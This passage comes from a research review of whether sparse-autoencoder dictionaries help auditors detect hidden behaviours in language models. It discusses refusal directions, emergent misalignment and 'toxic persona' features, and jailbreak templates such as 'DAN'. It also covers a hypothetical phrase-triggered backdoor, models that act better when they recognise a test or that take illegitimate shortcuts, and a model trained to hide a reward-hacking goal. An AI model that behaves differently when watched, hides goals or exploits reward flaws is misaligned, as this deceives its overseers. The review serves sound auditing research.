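Here Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on activation i, and t sets how much the worst cases count. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose nine activations have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4, but with t = 2 the tilted loss is about 3.85, so training would concentrate on the tenth.

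In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting the loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it produced features for more of the rare tokens, and descriptions that better predicted when a feature would activate. The features also became broader, which makes them less suitable for precise changes to the model. Tilting the loss doesn't require guessing which rare concept matters, but the concept still has to be in the text.

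### Starting from a large collection

Learning from errors works well by the usual measures when there is plenty of text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept a general dictionary fixed and trained 1,024 extra features to predict its error, x − x̂. They then added this prediction to x̂ to improve the reconstruction. The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The last two columns are for a dictionary fine-tuned in full on the subject.

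| Subject | General dictionary | With 1,024 extra features | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, on general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian text | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The original dictionary scored 0.719 on general text, and adding the extra features changed this by less than 1%. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on each subject but made the dictionary much worse on everything else. That would be a serious problem in an audit, because the suspected subject may be the wrong one. With all three sets of extra features added at once, the score on general text was still at least 0.712.

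Some of the new features were clearly missing from the general dictionary, whose closest match to a feature for oxygen in chemistry was one for numerical thresholds. But most of the benefit seems to come from reserving slots for the subject rather than from learning from errors. When Koriagin and colleagues simply added 1,024 new features to the dictionary and trained only those on the subject, reconstruction was slightly better than with learning from errors for chemistry and Russian, and about the same for UN debates. However, this approach used more active features per token and did a little more damage on general text.

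The researchers had to name the subject and supply a billion tokens of text on it. When they stopped training before 100 million tokens, the half-trained features could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. Collecting a billion tokens of chemistry or Russian text is easy, but an auditor who suspects that a model treats one company's researchers differently would have to generate nearly all of the text, which risks accidents.

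O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue for giving up general dictionaries altogether. They trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on medical text alone, using 195,000 questions and answers totalling about 50 million tokens. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general dictionaries for the same models. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the examples from a general dictionary included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". A linear formula also predicted less of the remaining error from the activation, which suggests that fewer features were missing.

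The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features required for a subject. When they scored how well features matched their descriptions, they included only features with at least 250 examples in the medical text. This excluded the rarest features, which matter most in an audit. About 183,000 of the 195,000 questions also came from a single collection of medical entrance exams. One of the features they show responds to words that mark exceptions, which may reflect how examiners write questions more than it reflects medicine. The researchers needed to know in advance only that the subject was medicine. An auditor who followed their advice would need a separate dictionary for every subject of concern, and would have none for a danger that belongs to no particular subject.

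### Covering every known danger at once

Another approach is to collect text on as many dangers as possible. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, combined 51 public sources of harmful requests, jailbreaks, safety conversations and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They mixed this text with an equal amount of general text, for a total of 654 million tokens, and used the mixture to continue training a general dictionary of 131,072 features for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

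The share of variance explained rose from 0.730 to 0.843 on safety text and stayed about the same on general text (0.756 before and 0.760 after). Including general text apparently prevented the damage that full fine-tuning caused in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments. Unlike in the textbook comparison, fine-tuning changed the features considerably. The average cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions was 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. A likely reason is longer training, since the textbook collections had at most 10 million tokens.

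Li and colleagues identified safety features by comparing how often each feature activated on harmful prompts and on ordinary instructions. By this measure, the number of safety features rose from 54,390 to 58,729. The measure is broad because it counts any feature that is relatively more common on the harmful prompts. Even among the 50 highest-scoring features in the original dictionary, the researchers judged ten to be unrelated to safety, including one for beauty treatments.

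The labels of the new safety features are more informative than their number. Most describe harmful topics such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes. Others describe well-known jailbreaks, including instructions to take on the persona "DAN" or to answer in "Developer Mode". Li and colleagues note that these templates are common in the jailbreak collections they used.

Better coverage of safety text did not reliably help with their own purpose, which was choosing training examples. They used the features to choose 2,400 examples for teaching models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. When they chose with the new dictionary instead of the original, a score that combines both aims (with a maximum of 100) rose by 0.88 points for one model and fell by 2.93 for another.

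Such a dictionary would be a good starting point for an auditor, who would not have to guess which of the known dangers a particular model has. But it only works if somebody has already written the danger down. The "DAN" feature formed because users had invented that jailbreak, and researchers had collected many examples of it, before anyone trained the dictionary.

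## Do chat logs and examples of misbehaviour reveal what web text misses?

An auditor who adds chat logs to a dictionary's training text assumes only that the fault shows up in conversation, which is a weaker assumption than that it involves biological weapons. Web pages contain few exchanges in which someone asks a chatbot for something harmful, so a dictionary trained on them may lack features for how the model handles such requests.

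### The refusal direction in a small chat model

In 2024, a group of researchers tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters. They trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the model's middle layer, using 400 million tokens of text for each. They took the text for one from the Pile and for the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Both kinds of text included the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so a web page had the same format as a user's message.

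Neither dictionary was better overall by the usual measure, variance explained. Each scored about 81% on the kind of text it was trained on and about 75% on the other kind.

The researchers then checked how well each dictionary captured something they already knew to be in the model. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. This refusal direction is a difference between two averages:

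r = (average of x over harmful requests) − (average of x over harmless requests)

Here x is the activation at the last token before the model's reply. The researchers used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. To find out how much of r a dictionary preserves, they replaced every x with its reconstruction and took the same difference. The offset b cancels, which leaves

r̂ = Σᵢ dᵢ vᵢ

where dᵢ is the average strength of feature i on the harmful requests minus its average strength on the harmless ones. If a dictionary has a feature for "harmful request, about to refuse", that feature should supply most of r̂. Otherwise r̂ is a sum of many loosely related features, and may not point in the direction of r at all.

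The chat dictionary's r̂ was much closer to r than the web dictionary's. The researchers also took the features with the largest differences dᵢ and adjusted their weights to match r as closely as possible. They needed more than 32 features from the web dictionary to beat a single feature from the chat dictionary.

The chat dictionary's features were also easier to understand. Two of its top three were active on the markers at the end of harmful requests, and the third on the markers at the end of harmless ones. The web dictionary's top three included a feature for line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web feature closest to r seemed to respond to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred. An auditor would probably label that feature "mentions of harm", and could not tell from it whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers suggest that this happened because web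 text often mentions harm but seldom contains a harmful instruction.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The group trained two more dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model dictionary trained on chat logs reconstructed r better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text, although r came from the chat model. Training on users' messages alone, with only 100 million tokens, also beat training on web text.

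This was a preliminary study of one small model, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. Some of the difference could be chance, but probably not all of it, because the base-model dictionaries showed the same pattern.

The bigger limitation for an auditor is that the researchers knew the target beforehand. They computed r from labelled requests and then searched each dictionary for it. The study therefore shows how to repair a known gap but not how to discover one. An auditor with only the web dictionary would have seen that it explained 75% of the variance on chat text, but could not have told from that figure that refusal was missing.

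### Do web-text dictionaries transfer to chat models?

If chat training leaves most of a model's features as they were, a general dictionary may need little change. Earlier in 2024, the same group tested whether dictionaries trained on a base model still work on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base model's dictionary did about as well as the chat model's own.

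However, the dictionaries did not transfer for an early Gemma model, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. They also failed on exceptionally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and often occurred at the start of a text. For Mistral, training on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem with large activations and produced a dictionary comparable to one trained from scratch on 800 million.

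But most of these tests used text from the Pile. When the group tried about 50 chat instructions with Mistral's replies, both dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well than on the Pile.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. The researchers trained dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text using the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching to chat text increased the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. The Qwen models lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models' base training data. Dictionaries trained on chat models with chat text still did better in every setting, despite having only a quarter as many training tokens.

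The researchers argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate, and seldom creates new ones. They call this feature drift. They tested this on tokens where the base and chat versions of a model had clearly different activations. Of the features active in either version on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. The old dictionary still described the chat model's activations fairly well, but with a different selection of features.

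Their main example was refusal. They computed a refusal direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then ranked the features of a dictionary trained only on the base model and web text. They ranked the features twice by the same kind of difference as dᵢ above, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features, so many features had come to respond to harmful instructions after chat training. Adding a combination of the chat model's top 64 features to its activations on harmless requests made it refuse about half of them, while a combination of the base model's top 64 made it refuse fewer than 5%.

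So a dictionary trained only on web text can contain features that matter for refusal, but it captures the refusal direction only partially. The best combination of 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, so it captured only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). This fits the earlier result for Qwen, where it took dozens of features from the web dictionary to match one from the chat dictionary.

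Drift also creates a labelling problem, because a label based on web text may describe what the feature did before chat training. An auditor can see the feature's new role only by running harmful requests through the chat model or searching chat text for new examples. Galichin and colleagues found the drifted features using four public collections of harmful instructions, so they too knew what to look for.

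Chat text doesn't recover everything that a dictionary trained on web text loses. In their work on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues also trained classifiers on the dictionaries' reconstructions. On unfamiliar jailbreaks, the classifier for a web-text dictionary scored 0.048 lower than one using raw activations. Further training on chat data only reduced this gap to 0.039, so most of the loss was caused by something other than a lack of chat data.

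To add the chat data, the team tried training dictionaries from scratch, fine-tuning existing ones, and resetting some features before fine-tuning in case the old features were already committed to other concepts. They found no systematic difference between these methods in how well the classifiers worked, as long as the text included the model's replies.

At least one major release has since included fine-tuning on chat. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe Google's public dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. For each chat model, they took a dictionary trained on general text and trained it further on conversations. The users' prompts came from two public collections, but the Gemma model itself wrote the replies. Using the model's own replies is sensible for an audit, because a fault peculiar to that model would not appear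 in ordinary chat logs, which contain other models' replies. The fault will still appear only if one of the prompts happens to bring it out.

### How to feed conversations to a dictionary

Researchers usually prepare training text by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal blocks, often of 2,048 tokens. With chat logs, this can put a question about cooking after an unrelated conversation about tax. The model's activation on each token depends on the earlier tokens in the block, so the dictionary learns from activations that the cooking question would not produce on its own. A cut can also separate a reply from the request that prompted it.

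*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes running each conversation through the model separately, with the same turn markers as in its chat training. The paper compares this method, FAST ("finetuning-aligned sequential training"), with blocks of web text and blocks of chat text on seven Llama and Qwen models. For Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4o rated features from 1 to 5 by how clear a pattern their five strongest passages shared. Features scoring 4 or 5 made up 7.0% of the total with web blocks, 10.2% with chat blocks and 21.1% with FAST. On this measure, keeping conversations separate helped more than switching from web text to chat.

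Results were different for the turn markers, which matter because the refusal direction comes from the last of them, just before the model replies. In one dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B, the kind of text made most of the difference. Switching from web blocks to chat blocks reduced the squared error on the markers to about a thirteenth, and keeping conversations separate then almost halved the remaining error.

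FAST kept nearly all of its advantage when the researchers cut its maximum conversation length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, so longer context probably explains little of that advantage. They also put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, and the training signal became noisier during the first 100 steps. These tests support their explanation that unrelated context harms training.

FAST's value for an audit is less clear. Li and colleagues did not test whether it finds more features for harmful behaviour. They trained each dictionary on only 41 million tokens, a tenth of what the 2024 refusal study used. Most features in the Gemma dictionary that Ghosh and colleagues tested had not settled at 50 million tokens, so more training might change the features in the FAST comparison and perhaps the result. The ratings also rely on top passages, and in BERT even random directions had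 top passages that shared a pattern.

Keeping conversations whole is still useful in practice. If something in a user's first message triggers a fault in the model's fifth reply, the relevant activations exist only when both messages are in the model's context.

### Half a per cent of misalignment data

An auditor can also add examples of the model misbehaving. Researchers have done this while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

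*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes dictionaries of 131,072 features for two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens, about 70% web text from the Pile, 30% chat logs from LMSYS and 0.5% misalignment data (insecure code and bad medical advice). The researchers then fine-tuned each model on another set of bad medical advice to make it misaligned, and looked for the features that had shifted most.

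Half a per cent of the mix is about 2.5 million tokens. A concept present in one in every 100 of those would occur once in 20,000 tokens of the whole mix. Anthropic's measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that a dictionary with 131,072 active features has about an even chance of learning a concept that occurs once in 131,000 tokens. On that rough estimate, half a per cent could easily be enough to add features.

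However, an auditor looking for an unknown fault can't include this kind of data, because no one has yet identified the fault or collected examples of it. In this study, the dictionary learned from the same kind of bad advice that later made the models misaligned.

To test whether the misalignment data mattered, the researchers trained three more dictionaries without it for one layer of Llama: one on web text and chat, one on chat alone and one on web text alone. The two trained with chat still found the relevant features well, while the one trained only on web text found substantially fewer. The researchers say they are "not super confident" in this result, which rests on one dictionary for each mix.

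If it holds, the half per cent was largely unnecessary, and ordinary chat logs supplied most of what was needed. One likely reason is that those logs already contain a lot of attempted misuse. The Llama feature that the researchers call an "evil persona" was most active on "DAN" jailbreaks, in which users ask the model to act evil. Another feature was active on opposites in general and on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, in which users tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would.

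When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the 200 Llama features that shifted most were the same each time. These included all ten that the researchers had singled out as relevant to misalignment, so those ten do not seem to be an accident of one run. But many of the ten also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually by less, so a rise in an "evil" feature does not prove that a model has become misaligned.

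### Web text contains villains too

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found similar features using a larger dictionary and no chat logs. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, using only text from the model's pretraining data. They then applied it to versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after learning to give bad advice or write insecure code. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

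Web text may have worked better for GPT-4o than for Llama because the GPT-4o dictionary had 16 times as many features and about 200 times as much training text. The frequency argument predicts such an improvement. The studies also used different models and searched for features differently, so dictionary size may not be the whole explanation.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives a more direct reason to expect such features in web text. The study found similar features in four open models from three families and ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment. The highest-ranked documents included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The models' real training data are not public, so the researchers used an open collection of web text instead. The result still makes it plausible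 that models learn misaligned characters from ordinary text, and that a dictionary can learn them from such text too.

This is encouraging for auditors, who may not need examples of misbehaviour to get features for familiar kinds of malice. But villains are an easy case because they are common in fiction. Web text and old chat logs are unlikely to contain many examples of less familiar misbehaviour, such as a model giving only positive feedback to one company's researchers.

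An auditor also has to find the right feature in the dictionary. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million features down to 1,000 candidates by comparing the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts chosen because they might bring out misaligned answers. They then tested which candidates changed the model's behaviour. With the toxic persona feature they identified, they could sometimes detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before it showed in the model's sampled answers. An auditor could use the feature in the same way on a new model, without first provoking a bad answer. But to find it, the researchers needed models they already knew were misaligned.

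## Is choosing the text the same guess as writing red-team prompts?

In most of the studies so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for before they chose the text. The circularity argument turns this into a general case against searching for unknown dangers with a dictionary:

1. A dictionary usually has a feature for a concept only if the concept occurs often enough in its training text.
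2. If ordinary text seldom contains the concept, somebody has to choose extra text that does.
3. Choosing that text takes a hypothesis about the danger.
4. Anyone with that hypothesis can also write red-team prompts from it, and these would show the behaviour directly.
5. So a dictionary adds nothing to coverage, the share of a model's hidden behaviours that a method could have detected. It finds no danger that nobody has imagined.

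*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument about image classifiers. Most interpretability tools analyse a model on a particular dataset, so they can only show how it handles inputs that the user could collect in advance. A user who already has the revealing inputs may learn as much by looking at the model's answers to them.

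To test such tools, the researchers implanted 12 trojans in a classifier, each a fault that a specific trigger switches on. One trojan made the classifier label about 31% of photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The researchers then tried 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. Even on images with a trigger pasted in, most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking the trigger.

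This is good evidence about attribution tools, but it only partly applies to dictionaries. An attribution tool explains one decision at a time, while a dictionary learns from millions of activations and may respond to a concept when the trigger is absent. The trojans also tied one visual pattern to one wrong label. A language model with a hidden goal might involve more internal processing, some of which could show up on inputs that don't trigger the behaviour.

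### How exact each guess has to be

Step 1 fits the measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet, at least as a tendency. Step 2 has exceptions, such as the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o learned from ordinary pretraining text.

Step 3 is true but vague, because it leaves open how exact the hypothesis must be. For refusal, it was enough to guess that the concept would appear in conversations with chatbots. In the earlier worked example, the rare concept had to appear in only one of every 10,000 added tokens to break even. An auditor can therefore be wrong about nearly every detail and still get the feature, provided the subject is roughly right.

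A red-teamer often needs to be more exact. Suppose a fraction q of prompts on the right subject happen to contain the trigger, and the model misbehaves whenever it does. If a red-teamer writes n such prompts independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 2,000 prompts, roughly the number of transcripts in each of the saboteur audits by Treutlein and colleagues, P is 86% if one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, but only 2% if one in 100,000 does. When the trigger is a particular phrase, q could be far smaller than that, and knowing the subject would hardly help.

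Red-teaming needs far fewer examples of the trigger, though. In the 86% case, the red-teamer would expect only about two of the 2,000 prompts to contain it, and one bad answer is enough. Measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that a dictionary with a million active features has an even chance of learning a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens, which is about a thousand times in a billion tokens of training text.

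So a dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature for a rare trigger from text that is merely on the right subject. It can learn a feature for the subject or for the kind of wrongdoing involved, but that is useful only if the model represents either of these when the trigger is absent.

### Reading about a danger without acting on it

Text that gives the dictionary its feature often would not make the model misbehave, contrary to the assumption in step 4. A model represents sabotage when it processes a news story about sabotage, even if it doesn't sabotage anything. The dictionary's training text is therefore easier to produce than a successful red-team prompt. Anthropic got its features for biological weapons from synthetic text on the subject, without having to make Claude 3 Sonnet help anyone build one.

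But a feature learned this way may show only that the model represents the concept of sabotage. The web dictionary's feature for harmful words in the small Qwen model was probably of this kind, whereas GPT-4o's toxic persona feature did affect the model's behaviour. An auditor has to strengthen or suppress a feature and watch the model's answers to tell which kind it is, because the feature's label isn't enough.

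Another problem with red-teaming is that a model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one such test.

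There is some evidence that recent models both consider whether they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a programming environment that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, it covers a single environment, and a real test wouldn't include such a line. Still, if a model reacts like this, a red-teamer could miss a fault even with the right subject and the right trigger.

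Activations may help here, because they can show that the model has recognised a test even when its answer does not. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own finding that, in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readouts of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. An auditor can look for this awareness without special foresight, because every audit is a test and the concept of being tested should be common in audit transcripts.

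But such a readout shows only that a clean answer is less trustworthy than it looks, not how the model would have behaved otherwise. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Another response is to make the tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that helps with this by simulating realistic deployment. The tool is built on Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic that expands short seed instructions into long test conversations, so someone still has to write the seeds.

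### An invented case in four situations

Suppose a chat model advises town councils on what to buy. It compares bids fairly unless a bidder's letter contains the words "as agreed in Tromsø", in which case it recommends a firm called Halden, whatever the price. The subject is public purchasing and the trigger is the phrase. An auditor might know both, only one, or neither.

| What the auditor knows | Red-team prompts | Dictionary with chosen text |
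| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and trigger | Can succeed with one prompt | Can succeed, but is unnecessary |
| Subject only | Will probably fail | Can succeed if the model treats Halden differently even without the phrase |
| Trigger only | Can succeed by trying the phrase on many subjects | Can succeed if the phrase changes revealing features on other subjects |
| Neither | Needs luck | Needs luck with both the training text and the audit prompts |

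If the auditor knows both, the circularity argument is right. The auditor writes one council's request twice, with and without the phrase, and compares the recommendations. A dictionary might help explain why the phrase works, but the auditor doesn't need one to find the fault.

Suppose the auditor knows only the subject, and the phrase occurs in one purchasing conversation in 100,000, which is a generous assumption. Two thousand red-team prompts would then have the 2% chance calculated above. If the auditor trains a dictionary on a billion tokens, 1% of them from purchasing conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, the data will include about 10,000 of these conversations. The expected number containing the phrase is 0.1, so the dictionary will almost certainly have no feature for the trigger.

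The dictionary could easily have a feature for rigged bids, however. If one in a thousand of the purchasing tokens concerned favouritism towards a supplier, the concept would occur 10,000 times in the whole mix, or ten times in every million tokens. A dictionary with a million active features would probably learn it. The auditor could then run ordinary purchasing requests through the model and check whether that feature becomes active when Halden is among the bidders. If it does, the auditor has a lead that the model's answers could not have given, since they were all fair. If the model computes nothing unusual about Halden until it reads the phrase, the auditor will find nothing this way, just as the red team found nothing.

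An auditor might also know only the trigger, for instance after finding the phrase in an old log. Red-teaming works well here, because the auditor can insert the phrase into prompts on several hundred everyday subjects, and only one of them needs to involve competing bids. With a dictionary, the auditor would compare the active features with and without the phrase. A general dictionary may be enough, because buying and recommending are common concepts. If features for suppliers appeared in a conversation about cooking, the auditor would have reason to suspect purchasing before anyone had tried a prompt about it. The auditor would also have to test some harmless phrases, since adding any words changes some features.

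When the auditor knows about neither purchasing nor the phrase, a red-teamer has to come up with both together. A general dictionary helps only if it learned a suitable feature from its training text and generic audit prompts activate that feature. Its one advantage is that neither the text nor the prompts strictly need to contain the phrase. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, or searching its weights, would in principle avoid both guesses.

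Whether a dictionary adds anything to red-teaming therefore depends largely on how often hidden behaviours leave traces when their triggers are absent. This is an empirical question, and researchers can measure the rate in models with known faults.

### Choosing prompts in AuditBench

The AuditBench study contains the broadest comparison of this kind. Its 56 test models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of teaching them (documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it) and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten predictions about what was hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

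With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding transcripts from Petri lowered this to 30.9%. Petri ran each of its 106 default seed instructions three times, and the investigator received summaries of the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or strange. Most of the seeds create opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours are related to sabotage. The seeds were therefore a poor guess about these models, although they were a reasonable guess about what matters in an AI model generally.

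The average hides large differences between behaviours. Some of the models defer to users who are wrong, and the investigator identified this in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri's long conversations help with behaviours that a single question brings out only sometimes. The investigator did better with plain chat on models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, identifying this in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 with Petri.

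The second result needs explaining, because the investigator could still chat with the model as before. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, however, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Investigators with plain chat almost never raised that idea. A wrong guess about prompts can therefore not only fail but also draw attention away from better ones. An auditor could be distracted in the same way by a dictionary full of features for a danger the model doesn't have.

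The three most successful tools had another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, with an optional hint from the investigator. They differed in what the test model had to do with the prompts:

- continue a piece of raw text outside any chat (58.0% success);
- write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%);
- continue an answer whose first words the tool supplied (51.6%).

When the investigator had to write the prompts for these methods itself, it did no better than with plain chat (34.5–35.0%). Part of the gain may come from the tool doing work the investigator had neglected, rather than from variety, because the investigator never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

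The gains were also concentrated in models trained on documents. On those models, raw text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because it resembles how they learned about their behaviour. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then received training that explicitly penalised confessing. On these, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than it.

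The good results matter for the circularity argument because they show that red-teaming does not always need a specific hypothesis. A model that had not been told the behaviour wrote prompts in bulk, and for many of the test models this was enough. However, the task was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the investigator knew there was a hidden behaviour to find and people had thought up all 14 behaviours beforehand.

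### What the dictionary results leave open

The dictionary tool, which helped little across the benchmark, used 50 fixed prompts general enough to suit every test model. Many asked the model about itself. One asked what it would reveal in debug mode, and another asked what secret advice it would give a successor. Using these prompts also means guessing that a model will represent its hidden behaviour when someone asks about secrets.

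That guess sometimes works, as it did for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs on that model with the dictionary, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both tools read activations from the same prompts, though at different layers. The prompts had evidently brought out the relevant information, and some of it was lost in the dictionary, its labels or the investigator's use of them. Two of the tools that wrote varied prompts did about as well as the oracle, with 15 successes each, so reading activations was not necessary for finding this behaviour.

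If the same prompts never activated anything relevant in the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, no dictionary could have compensated for that, whatever text it was trained on.

AuditBench did not test the choice of training text, because all the dictionary runs used the same ready-made dictionary. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released it for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues later altered. Goodfire trained the dictionary on chat logs from LMSYS, then removed about 3.5% of its features because they were harmful or dead. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Removing them was sensible for a public release, but an auditor might have wanted some of them.

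The dictionary's poor performance is therefore weak evidence about whether better text would have helped. To find out, someone would have to give the same investigator separate dictionaries for the same test model, trained on general text, text about the right subject, and text about a wrong subject. The audit prompts would also have to raise the right subject, or all the dictionaries might fail for that reason, regardless of their training text.

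### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue in a position paper for using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts. This doesn't necessarily contradict step 5, although it sounds as if it does. A footnote defines an unknown concept as one that the researcher cannot specify in advance as the answer to their question, so the concept itself may be familiar. For instance, a researcher may know all about surprise without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

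Peng and colleagues describe how a dictionary can answer that kind of question. Researchers train one on embeddings of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe what those features respond to. In the work they cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model for ideas, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. The researchers had to choose headlines as their text, but they didn't have to name surprise in advance as a possible predictor of clicks.

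The same procedure has revealed unwelcome patterns that nobody had specified. When applied to the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, it showed that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. In the invented case, an auditor could collect purchasing conversations and look for features that predict when the model recommends an expensive bid. The auditor would need to know only the subject and have a way to mark suspicious outcomes, though some of the conversations would have to contain the phrase.

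Other discoveries concern what a model computes before it answers. In one experiment that Peng and colleagues discuss, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this. The researchers chose the prompt without guessing the plan, and nothing the model had written by then showed what it was planning, so the experiment is evidence against step 4. However, "rabbit" is an easy case for a dictionary because rabbits are common in ordinary text.

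Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery, because researchers can check the suggested concept directly, without relying on the feature. In an audit, a red-teamer could test hypotheses drawn from a dictionary, as the investigator did with the model sceptical of AI regulation. But checking only removes false leads. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, it gives the red-teamer no hypothesis about that concept to test.

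The circularity argument and the position paper are therefore mostly about different kinds of ignorance. A dictionary can help an auditor who has the right text and doesn't know what in it matters, but it is unreliable when the text seldom contains the relevant concept. Step 5 is too strong because choosing a body of text usually takes a less specific guess than naming the danger in it, and may take a much less specific one than guessing a trigger.

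It is less certain how much this helps in practice. Peng and colleagues list discovering undesirable behaviour in language models as a future use, and the successes they describe in most detail involve headlines, poetry and arithmetic. In the best-known audit where a dictionary helped expose a hidden goal, the model had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and its training data included documents describing those flaws.

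## Have audits succeeded only because the incriminating documents were in the data?

In that audit, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and four teams of other researchers tried to work out what it was. Anthropic has since given the same task to automated agents with different tools and different access to the training data, so the results give some idea of how much the incriminating documents mattered.

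### The hidden goal

A reward model scores answers. Developers train it to predict which answers people prefer, then train a chat model to produce answers that score highly. The scores only approximate people's preferences, so the chat model can learn to exploit errors in the scores, for example by flattering users.

The test model in the game is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. In the first, the data included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. In the second stage, researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

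An auditor who notices chocolate in a soup recipe has found only one symptom. To win, the auditor must find the common cause of such symptoms, which is that the model knows of these supposed errors in reward models and exploits them.

### The first automated auditors

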